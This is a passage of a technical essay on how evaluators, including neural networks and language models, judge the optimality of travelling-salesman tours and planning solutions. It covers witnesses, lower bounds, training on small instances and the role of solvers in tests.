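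Two tours through the same cities may also share most of their edges. An evaluator that ignores the shared edges makes errors only on the rest. If the tours differ by a single 2-opt swap, each has only two edges that the other lacks. The evaluator is then 99% accurate when the tours' costs differ by half the length of an edge, however many cities there are.

The formula can't produce an accuracy below 50%, because its errors favor neither tour. MacGregor's volunteers scored below 50% on tours with crossings, so their mistakes were not all random. Asking people to measure more carefully would reduce random errors, but it might not help those who assume that a tour with a crossing must be longer.

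An evaluator that compares two tours by adding up written distances makes a different kind of error. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of a slip on each edge, and any slip makes its answer no better than a guess. It would be right 98% of the time at 25 cities and 91% at 100, whatever the gap. The assumption about slips is pessimistic, because a small one often leaves the order of the two tours unchanged. But accuracy can still fall with size even when the percentage gap stays constant.

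### Asking a network whether a shorter tour exists

Judging a single tour requires some idea of how short the best tour could be. Prates, Avelar and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to train a network for this in *Learning to Solve NP-Complete Problems*. Their network received a set of cities and a target cost, and was trained to predict whether any tour had a lower cost.

The model is a *graph neural network*, which stores a list of numbers for each city and each edge. Each edge starts with its length and the target cost. Over 32 rounds, the network passes messages between cities and edges and updates their numbers. It then computes a score for each edge and turns the average score into a probability that a tour below the target cost exists.

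For training, Prates and colleagues generated about a million maps with 20 to 40 random cities and computed the optimal tours with Concorde. Each map supplied two questions. In one, the target was 2% above the optimal cost, so the right answer was "yes". In the other, it was 2% below, so the right answer was "no". They then tested the network on new problems with targets closer to the optimum or further from it. The table shows its accuracy when the target was 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% above or below the optimal cost:

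| Distances | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| between cities on a map | 66% | 80% | 98% | 100% |
| random, but obeying the triangle inequality | 57% | 64% | 82% | 96% |
| random, without restriction | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Accuracy depended heavily on the cost gap, as it did when GPT-4o compared the lengths of drawn paths. It also depended on the kind of distances. With unrestricted random distances, the network did no better than guessing even at a 10% gap, so it had not learned a method that works for tours in general.

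This task is close to a single-solution verdict. If the target is the length of a given tour, "yes" means that the tour is suboptimal. The network receives neither that tour nor another to compare it with, so it has to estimate how short a tour could be. Prates and colleagues repeated the question with different targets and obtained estimates of the optimal length that were off by 1.5% on average. Someone could use such an estimate to reject a tour with a gap of 10%, but not to certify that a tour is optimal.

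Judging a real tour would be harder than this test in one respect, because the target for an optimal tour equals the optimal cost, while every "no" question in the test had a target at least 1% below it. When the target was exactly the optimal cost, the network's average probability of "yes" was above 50% at every size plotted. It would therefore tend to reject optimal tours by predicting that shorter ones exist.

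Accuracy for targets 2% from the optimum fell steadily as maps grew, reaching 50% at about 75 cities. For targets 10% from the optimum, accuracy stayed above 95% even on the largest maps tested, so the network could still judge tour length on large maps, but less precisely.

The more likely explanation is that the network's threshold moved. Prates and colleagues found that the network switched from "no" to "yes" at lower targets as the number of cities grew. They link this to the optimal tour becoming shorter relative to the number of cities. Suppose that on a large map the switch happens 5% below the optimum. The network then answers "yes" to targets 2% above and 2% below the optimum, so it gets half of them right, but it can still separate targets 10% above and below. Eight of its estimates for nine standard instances were too low, by 2% to 27%, which is consistent with this explanation.

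If this is right, adjusting the threshold for each size could restore much of the accuracy without retraining. Researchers could check this by comparing the network's probabilities for the two targets with each other instead of with 50%.

Prates and colleagues also report that the network outperformed two simple methods that build tours, one of them the nearest-neighbour rule. They compared how often each method correctly answered "yes". This favors the network because it ignores false "yes" answers, which the network can give because it answers without producing a tour as proof. The simple methods never give false "yes" answers, since they answer "yes" only after building a short enough tour.

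### Language models searching for the best tour

Balachandran and colleagues tested how problem size affects language models' ability to find an optimal tour. They gave nine models 800 problems with 6 to 13 cities, in eight levels of difficulty, and found the optimal tours by checking every possible one. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 56% of the problems, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o1 solved 46% to 48%. All four were *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best of the other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 13%.

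All the models struggled with more than ten cities. Their reasoning stopped getting longer at about 11 cities, but their accuracy kept falling. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages don't describe current systems.

Part of the fall may be due to the distribution of distances, which changed from level to level along with the number of cities. The scoring also counted a tour 1% longer than the optimum as a failure, and larger problems usually have more tours that close to the optimum. A model's score could therefore fall as problems grew even if its tours had the same cost gap at every size.

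Each model attempted every problem five times. Counting a problem as solved when any of the five tours was optimal raised most models' accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points. Balachandran and colleagues describe this as the result with a perfect verifier. For tours, a simple program can get the same result by discarding invalid tours and keeping the shortest of the rest. If any of the five is optimal, the program will keep an optimal tour, even though it can't verify that the tour is optimal.

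Selecting among attempts can't help when none of them is optimal. With many more attempts, GPT-4o's score on 100 easy problems rose from 42% to 95%, but its score on 100 hard ones barely improved. A judge that only picks the shortest candidate also can't determine when to stop searching, because that requires judging whether the best tour so far is optimal.

Balachandran and colleagues found that reasoning models did much better on 3SAT, a form of the SAT problem, than on tours. They suggest this is because 3SAT answers are easy to check, unlike the optimality of a tour. The o3-mini model solved 96% of the 3SAT problems and 56% of the tour problems, while o1 solved 89% and 46%.

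Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 13% on both the 3SAT and the tour problems. This fits the explanation based on checking, because a model that answers without long reasoning has little opportunity to check its attempts. But the 3SAT problems had at most 15 true-or-false variables, or 32,768 combinations, while the largest tour problems allowed about 240 million tours and also required adding up costs. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from checking.

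Comparing planning problems with the same number of objects separates size from other sources of difficulty. Debnath and colleagues did this when testing ways to predict the length of the optimal plan. Across all sizes, the number of objects had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with that length in their three test domains. Among problems with equal numbers of objects, a linear formula based on 28 simple features still reached a correlation of 0.94 in Logistics, 0.49 in Blocksworld and 0.17 in Mystery Blocksworld. Logistics problems with the same number of objects can thus have predictably different optimal costs, so reporting only the number of objects hides differences in difficulty.

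### Learning the order without the costs

Planning researchers often train networks to guide a search, and several have found that training a network to rank states works better than training it to predict each state's cost. In *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics*, Garrett, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2016) found that their ranking method outperformed one trained to predict the remaining cost.

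*Greedy best-first search* can work with inaccurate estimates because it always continues from the state with the lowest estimated remaining cost. In the delivery example, once package 1 is on board at A, three actions remain after loading package 2, but five remain after leaving for B. Estimates of 40 and 41 would correctly lead the search to load package 2, just as the exact values of 3 and 5 would.

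Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* that the order of states should be easier to learn than their true costs, because many sets of numbers give the right order but only one gives the true costs. Ordinary training on optimal plans also uses only the states those plans pass through, so a network can estimate the costs of those states perfectly and still give a lower cost to a bad state it never saw. Training on pairs of states avoids this by including the states the plan could have moved to but didn't.

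Some of these alternatives are as good as the state on the plan, for example when the driver loads the other package first. *Graph Learning for Planning* (2024) explains that a ranking method can allow ties between states reached from the same parent. The parent must rank lower than the next state on an optimal plan if actions have a positive cost.

A network can estimate plan costs accurately and still choose actions poorly. In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) trained networks on optimal plans to estimate the total cost of the best plan that starts with a given action. For the actions in the training plans, the best type of network was off by 0.54 on average. But its estimates for the other available actions differed from its estimates for those actions by only 0.71 on average, and were often identical, so its choices were largely random.

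The researchers fixed this by adding a penalty during training. It applied whenever the network's estimate for an action outside the plan was less than one unit above the optimal cost. The average difference rose from 0.71 to 4.69, while the error grew only slightly, to 0.70. They then ran the networks on ever larger problems, up to size 100, until they solved fewer than 30%. The table gives the largest size each network reached. The first column is for networks that estimated the cost from each resulting state:

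| Domain | Cost from each state | Cost of each action | Cost of each action, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52 | 5 | 54 |
| Ferry | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Floortile | 8 | 8 | 60 |
| Logistics | 47 | 50 | 100 |
| Rovers | 53 | 36 | 100 |
| Transport | 72 | 46 | 100 |

All three networks learned from the same optimal plans, so the penalty caused the difference between the last two columns. The result resembles Landesberg's finding that GPT-5's scores could track quality overall and still be poor at choosing among answers to the same question. However, the penalty trains the network to rate every action outside the given plan as worse, even one that belongs to another optimal plan. This does no harm when the network only has to pick one good action, but an evaluator trained this way might wrongly reject an optimal plan.

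### Problems larger than those in training

*Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner, 2026) distinguishes between generalizing to new states, new goals and new problem sizes. New sizes matter most for oversight, because researchers can certify optimal costs only for instances a solver can handle but want to use the evaluator on larger ones.

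Chrestien and colleagues tested this on three kinds of puzzle, training on 20,000 small examples of each. The table shows the share of problems solved by A\* when it used a network trained to rank and one trained to estimate cost:

| Puzzle | Size in training | Size in test | Ranking | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 3 boxes | 3 boxes | 99% | 97% |
| | | 5 boxes | 80% | 72% |
| | | 7 boxes | 55% | 42% |
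| Maze with teleports | 15 × 15 | 50 × 50 | 92% | 87% |
| | | 60 × 60 | 49% | 32% |
| Sliding puzzle | 5 × 5 | 5 × 5 | 88% | 80% |
| | | 7 × 7 | 39% | 32% |

Ranking did better at every size, but it didn't prevent the fall. The network still did well on mazes with 11 times as many squares as those in training, so a larger size is not always a problem in itself. But its success rate fell by almost half when the side grew from 50 to 60. The five-second limit on each search may explain part of this drop, because a larger maze takes longer to search even if the network ranks its states equally well.

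Hao, Trevizan and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding GBFS through Learned Pairwise Rankings*, trained networks on direct comparisons between two states. The training problems were small enough for an optimal planner to solve, with at most 21 blocks in Blocksworld, while the test problems had up to 488. There were 300 easy, 300 medium and 300 hard test problems across ten domains. With the better of two network designs, they compared training on costs with training on pairs:

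| Test problems | Solved after training on costs | Solved after training on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| easy | 252 | 266 |
| medium | 77 | 137 |
| hard | 16 | 18 |

Training on pairs helped most with the medium problems. In Blocksworld, it raised the number of medium problems solved from 0 to 20 out of 30. It made almost no difference on the hard problems, although each search had 30 minutes. Hao and colleagues note that the networks are slow to run, so some searches probably failed because they examined too few states. A conventional heuristic that needs no training solved 430 problems in all, slightly more than the best network's 421.

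None of these results includes the pairwise accuracy at each size, and the share of problems solved can fall even if that accuracy stays the same. A network that picks the best action 99% of the time would complete 82% of 20-action plans without a mistake, but only 37% of 100-action plans. The effect is weaker in a search, which can recover from mistakes, but longer plans still give the network more chances to make them. To measure how well a network judges, researchers should also score its choices one pair at a time, on both small and large instances.

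Some systems skip search and carry out the action they rank highest. Mangannavar, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Based Action Ranking for Planning*, report that a network trained to rank actions on small problems did better on much larger ones than networks that estimated costs. They attribute this to ranking being a simpler task, since the network only has to order the actions available in one state and doesn't need estimates that are consistent across all states.

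A later system of this kind was designed to work in new domains as well. Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli (2026), in *GADAR*, trained it on seven domains at a time and tested it on an eighth, which makes it possible to distinguish an unfamiliar size from an unfamiliar domain. The large test problems were up to ten times the size of those in training:

| Test | GADAR | Random actions |
|---|---|---|
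| unfamiliar domain, small problems | 36.2% | 28.9% |
| unfamiliar domain, large problems | 22.6% | 3.3% |
| familiar domain, large problems | 58.3% | not reported |

Both kinds of unfamiliarity lowered GADAR's success rate, and on large problems a new domain cut it by more than half. The success rate fell with problem size, but the larger problems gave much stronger evidence that GADAR had learned something useful, because random actions often solved the small ones. In Visitall, where the planner has to visit every square of a grid, random actions solved 99.7% of the small problems and GADAR solved all of them. On the large ones, random actions solved 6% and GADAR solved 68%.

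Plan length distinguishes GADAR's plans from random ones even on small problems. On small Visitall tasks, GADAR's plans averaged 36 steps and random plans 107, compared with 29 for a conventional planner. The conventional planner was satisficing, so its plans may also have been longer than necessary, and the gaps to the optimal cost could be larger than these averages suggest.

An unfamiliar description can also lower performance, even when size and optimal cost stay the same. Debnath and colleagues took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced the names of the facts and actions with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5-72B wrote valid plans for 67.5% of the original problems but only 40% of the renamed ones, although the optimal plans were the same length. Testers who make problems larger should therefore keep the wording and format constant, so that they don't mistake the effect of unfamiliar wording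 or format for that of size.

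## Helping an evaluator that cannot rank the solutions

An evaluator that struggles with large instances or small cost gaps may still be able to supervise the work with help. A program that adds up costs requires the least computation, so it makes sense to try that before a search or a proof.

### Computing validity and cost

If the problem statement gives all the rules and costs, a short program can rank any two solutions without a solver or a certified optimum. Running the program takes almost no time. Most of the work is putting the rules and solutions into a form the program can read.

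If the program also has the optimal cost, it can judge single solutions. *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark for planning under time-related constraints, uses a verifier that steps through a plan and returns "invalid" if the plan breaks a rule or misses the goal. Otherwise, the verifier compares the plan's length with the optimal cost and returns "suboptimal" or "optimal".

Checking validity alone would prevent some mistakes. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) compared 48 people who were given GPT-4's suggested plans for Blocksworld tasks with 49 who were given no suggestions. The suggestions made no significant difference to accuracy, time or mental effort. Three people accepted a wrong plan, and two of them submitted it, although the plan validator VAL would have rejected it at once. In another experiment, GPT-4 retried 50 Blocksworld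 tasks it had failed, this time with VAL's error messages, and solved 41. But VAL's messages concern validity, not cost.

A language model can also write the checking code itself. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a judge that runs code on each of two answers and uses the results to choose between them. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained judges to work this way in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*. A correct judgement earned the full reward only if it had the right format and its code ran without errors in at most three calls. Otherwise it earned a tenth of that. On general benchmarks, rather than plans or tours, the trained judges beat judges that reason only in text by up to 7.7% on pairwise comparisons and 6.4% on scoring single answers.

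### Searching for a witness

When nobody knows the optimal cost, a critic can look for a witness. If each independent try finds one with probability p, then k tries catch a suboptimal solution with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 and k = 20, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Reaching 99% takes 44 tries. Failed tries do not prove anything, however many there are.

The formula assumes that p is the same for every suboptimal solution. If the critic instead succeeds on 20% of tries for half of the suboptimal tours and never for the other half, the average is still 10%, but 20 tries catch only 49% of the tours, and more tries add almost nothing. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern in Balachandran and colleagues' experiment, where many more attempts helped greatly on easy tours and hardly at all on hard ones. Measuring the catch rate for 20 tries directly is therefore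 safer than calculating it from the success rate of one.

The tries may not be independent either. In Elhenawy and colleagues' system for drawn tours, one version of the critic revised the latest tour once per round. *Constraint-aware Path Planning from Natural Language Instructions Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the faster method, but a critic that keeps revising the same tour may never change its general layout. Separate tries from different starting tours are closer to the independence that the formula assumes.

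The critic is also more likely to succeed when the cost gap is large, because any lower-cost solution is a witness. *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* reports a trained language model whose tours were all valid and on average 0.67% longer than the optimum. On similar problems, such a critic would probably find a witness against a tour with a 5% gap on its first try, but could easily miss one if the gap were 0.3%. Keeping the best of several attempts helps. In *LLMPC* (2025), a language model planned how to control masses connected by springs, and sampling more plans and keeping the one with the lowest cost reduced the gap from an exact method from 8.21 times to 1.3 times.

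The critic has to provide a complete solution. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) describes a planning framework in which critics may respond to a rejected plan with an alternative plan, a partial plan or just their reasons. Of these responses, only the alternative plan can serve as a witness.

A critic's unsupported claim that a better solution exists is weak evidence. In *MathConstraint*, Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models 329 problems, such as finding a vertex cover of a limited size. The model had to produce a solution or report that none existed, and a solver had already established the right answer. Finding a plan that costs less than a given one is the same kind of problem.

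Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right about whether a solution existed in 72% of cases, but its full answer was correct in only 18.5%. Pati and colleagues conclude that deciding whether a solution exists is easier than constructing one. Claude's result only weakly supports this, because 69% of the problems had a solution, so always answering "yes" would have scored almost as well. The detailed figures imply that Claude answered "yes" about 300 times and supplied a valid solution 44 times. If a critic answered this way when asked whether a cheaper plan exists, an evaluator that trusted it without asking to see the cheaper plan would reject nearly every optimal plan.

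### Proved, refuted or undecided

If the search for a witness fails, a lower bound can still limit how much a solution wastes. Suppose the evaluator will accept any solution within x% of the optimal cost. The optimal cost lies somewhere between the lower bound and the cost of the best known solution, which leaves three possible verdicts:

- **Proved:** the solution is at most x% above the lower bound, so it is at most x% above the optimum.
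- **Refuted:** the solution is more than x% above the best known solution, which is the witness.
- **Undecided:** neither condition holds.

For example, a critic examines a tour of 105 km. A solver has proved a lower bound of 100 km, and the critic finds a shorter tour of 102 km. The first tour's gap is then at least 3 ÷ 102, or 2.9%, and at most 5%.

| Accepted gap | Tour of 105 km | Tour of 102 km |
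|---|---|---|
| 0% (must be optimal) | refuted | undecided |
| 2% | refuted | proved |
| 3% | undecided | proved |
| 5% | proved | proved |

The 105 km tour is certainly not optimal, but it is certainly within 5% of the optimum, so whether to reject it depends on how much the extra distance matters. Finding a tour of 101 km would refute the claim that the rival is optimal, while raising the lower bound to 102 km would prove it. Either may take a lot of computing time, and an evaluator that has to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the rival is optimal before then can only guess.

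For plans, language models can now write the lower bounds. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write a formula or short program for each of 13 planning domains, together with a proof that it never exceeds the optimal cost. The proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In one domain, a lift takes passengers to their floors, and the bound is

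2 × passengers waiting + passengers on board + other floors the lift must visit

Each waiting passenger has to get in and out, each passenger on board has to get out, and the lift needs at least one move for every floor. Treating the delivery truck as a lift and the packages as passengers, these counts give a lower bound of 2 × 2 + 0 + 2 = 6, which is the optimal cost. The proof shows that the bound is zero once the goal holds and that no action lowers it by more than the action costs. A plan has to bring the bound down to zero, so it must cost at least as much as the initial bound.

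Writing and proving a bound took about 70 minutes and cost $17.30 per domain on average. The proof covers tasks of any size in the domain, provided they meet its stated assumptions. Some test tasks had 57 times as many objects as the largest training task. Using these bounds, an A\* planner found optimal plans for 348 of 1,170 test tasks within five minutes each, compared with 272 for a leading conventional planner.

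Most of the tasks thus remained unsolved, but an evaluator can reach a three-way verdict without completing the search. The bound for the starting state is valid on its own, although it may be far below the optimal cost. The system handles only tasks in which every action costs 1, and three test tasks failed the check of assumptions. Pereira and colleagues also point out that a plan optimal for an inaccurate description may be wasteful in reality.

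### Training on small instances

If the bounds are too weak to decide most cases, researchers can train the evaluator on small instances with certified optima and test it on larger ones. This takes many solver runs and yields an accuracy rate, not a proof about any particular solution. Accuracy also often falls beyond the training sizes, as it did for the networks that guide planners. Testers need certified optima for the larger instances only if they want to label a solution optimal.

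Training can also show the evaluator where a plan goes wrong. Kumar and Cohen ran each of a language model's plans step by step and checked whether each action could begin an optimal plan from that point. In the two-trip delivery, this check would flag step 3, in which the truck leaves A without package 2. The action is possible, but it makes the plan two actions longer than necessary. In four of their five domains, they recorded each plan's first such action and its first impossible one, and added the correct choices to the model's instructions.

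Corrections collected on mazes of 10 by 10 squares raised the model's success on 15 by 15 mazes from 9% to 49%. This is evidence that the corrections help on larger problems, but the model succeeded if it reached the goal, even by a longer route than necessary. Most of the improvement may also have come from the corrections of impossible moves. In Blocksworld, Kumar and Cohen dropped the second kind of correction, which would have taught the model to follow a fixed strategy, because the model did not learn reliably in early runs that combined both kinds.

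The quality of the corrections also matters. On the smaller mazes, another model reached the goal 55% of the time when an exact program supplied the corrections and 35% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Randomly corrupting half of the program's corrections also lowered the rate to 35%.

### Whether tools spoil the test

An evaluator with a solver can score well without judging anything. Valmeekam and colleagues worry similarly about tests in which a person keeps pointing out a language model's mistakes until its plan works. They compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it. If the solver does all the ranking, the score is little evidence of how the evaluator would judge a research proposal, which no solver can score.

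Pati and colleagues provide evidence for this objection. They gave their twelve models the same problems again, now with up to eight rounds of running Python code, including general-purpose solvers. These are six of the results:

| Model | Correct without tools | Correct with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% |
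| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% | 36.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from eleventh place to fourth. Pati and colleagues report a mean gain of 28 percentage points, which is correct for the six leading models, but the mean for all twelve is about 20. They conclude that a test with tools measures "a different capability", the ability to turn a problem described in words into a working solver program.

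The gains may also be larger than on a typical set of problems, because the test included only problems that at least one leading model had failed. On an easier set, GPT-5.5 improved only from 87.6% to 91.7%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 82.7% to 71.8%. Stopping the models after four rounds instead of eight lowered scores by up to 37 points, although models that knew about the limit might have used their rounds better.

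The main reply to the objection is that real overseers have tools too. A logistics manager would calculate the lengths of two routes before comparing them, so forbidding calculation would make the test less realistic. The strength of this reply depends on the tool. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of AI judges that use tools, finds that most tools in a sample of 34 judges run code or search for information, while solvers serve more specialised purposes. Someone reviewing a research proposal can check its calculations and search the literature, but can't compute the best possible proposal.

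Using a solver also requires judgement, because someone has to decide whether it is solving the right problem. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) compared 13 models on 300 scheduling problems with and without a solver. With the solver, ten models produced more valid schedules and three produced fewer. The change in the share of valid schedules ranged from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 52.

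When the formal version of a problem is wrong, a solver can prove that a solution is optimal for the wrong problem. In Liu and colleagues' warehouse example, closed warehouses supplied customers because a rule was missing. *VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) looks for such errors by having the solver generate simple test cases. In one example, a timber company can store 200,000 units, but the formal version wrongly limits the stock to 20. The solver produces cases with stocks of 19, 20 and 21, and a language model checks them against the original description. The model can easily determine that 21 is allowed, which exposes the error.

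When a formal version passed every check, it was correct 91.5% of the time with GPT-4o and 78.5% with DeepSeek R1, averaged over four benchmarks. But only 34% and 23% of the correct versions, respectively, passed every check. The method fails when the formal version and the language model's reading share a mistake, such as misunderstanding "start time" in a shift schedule, because the evaluator then has a proof of optimality for the wrong task.

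### Choosing the tools for the test

Whether to allow a solver therefore depends on what the test is meant to find out:

| Question | What the evaluator should have |
|---|---|
| How well does it judge when no program can compute the cost? | the solutions without their costs, and no solver |
| Can it make good use of an AI critic? | the critic's witnesses and failed searches, and a program that checks validity and cost |
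| Can it set up the right problem? | the task in words, and a solver |
| How much waste would it let through at work? | all the tools and time it would have at work |

The first version is the most relevant to research proposals, and the last is the most relevant to deliveries and schedules. Even in the last version, testers can measure judgement by separately scoring the undecided cases, where the evaluator has neither a witness nor a strong enough lower bound when it answers. They can run the solver for longer afterwards to find out which answers were right.
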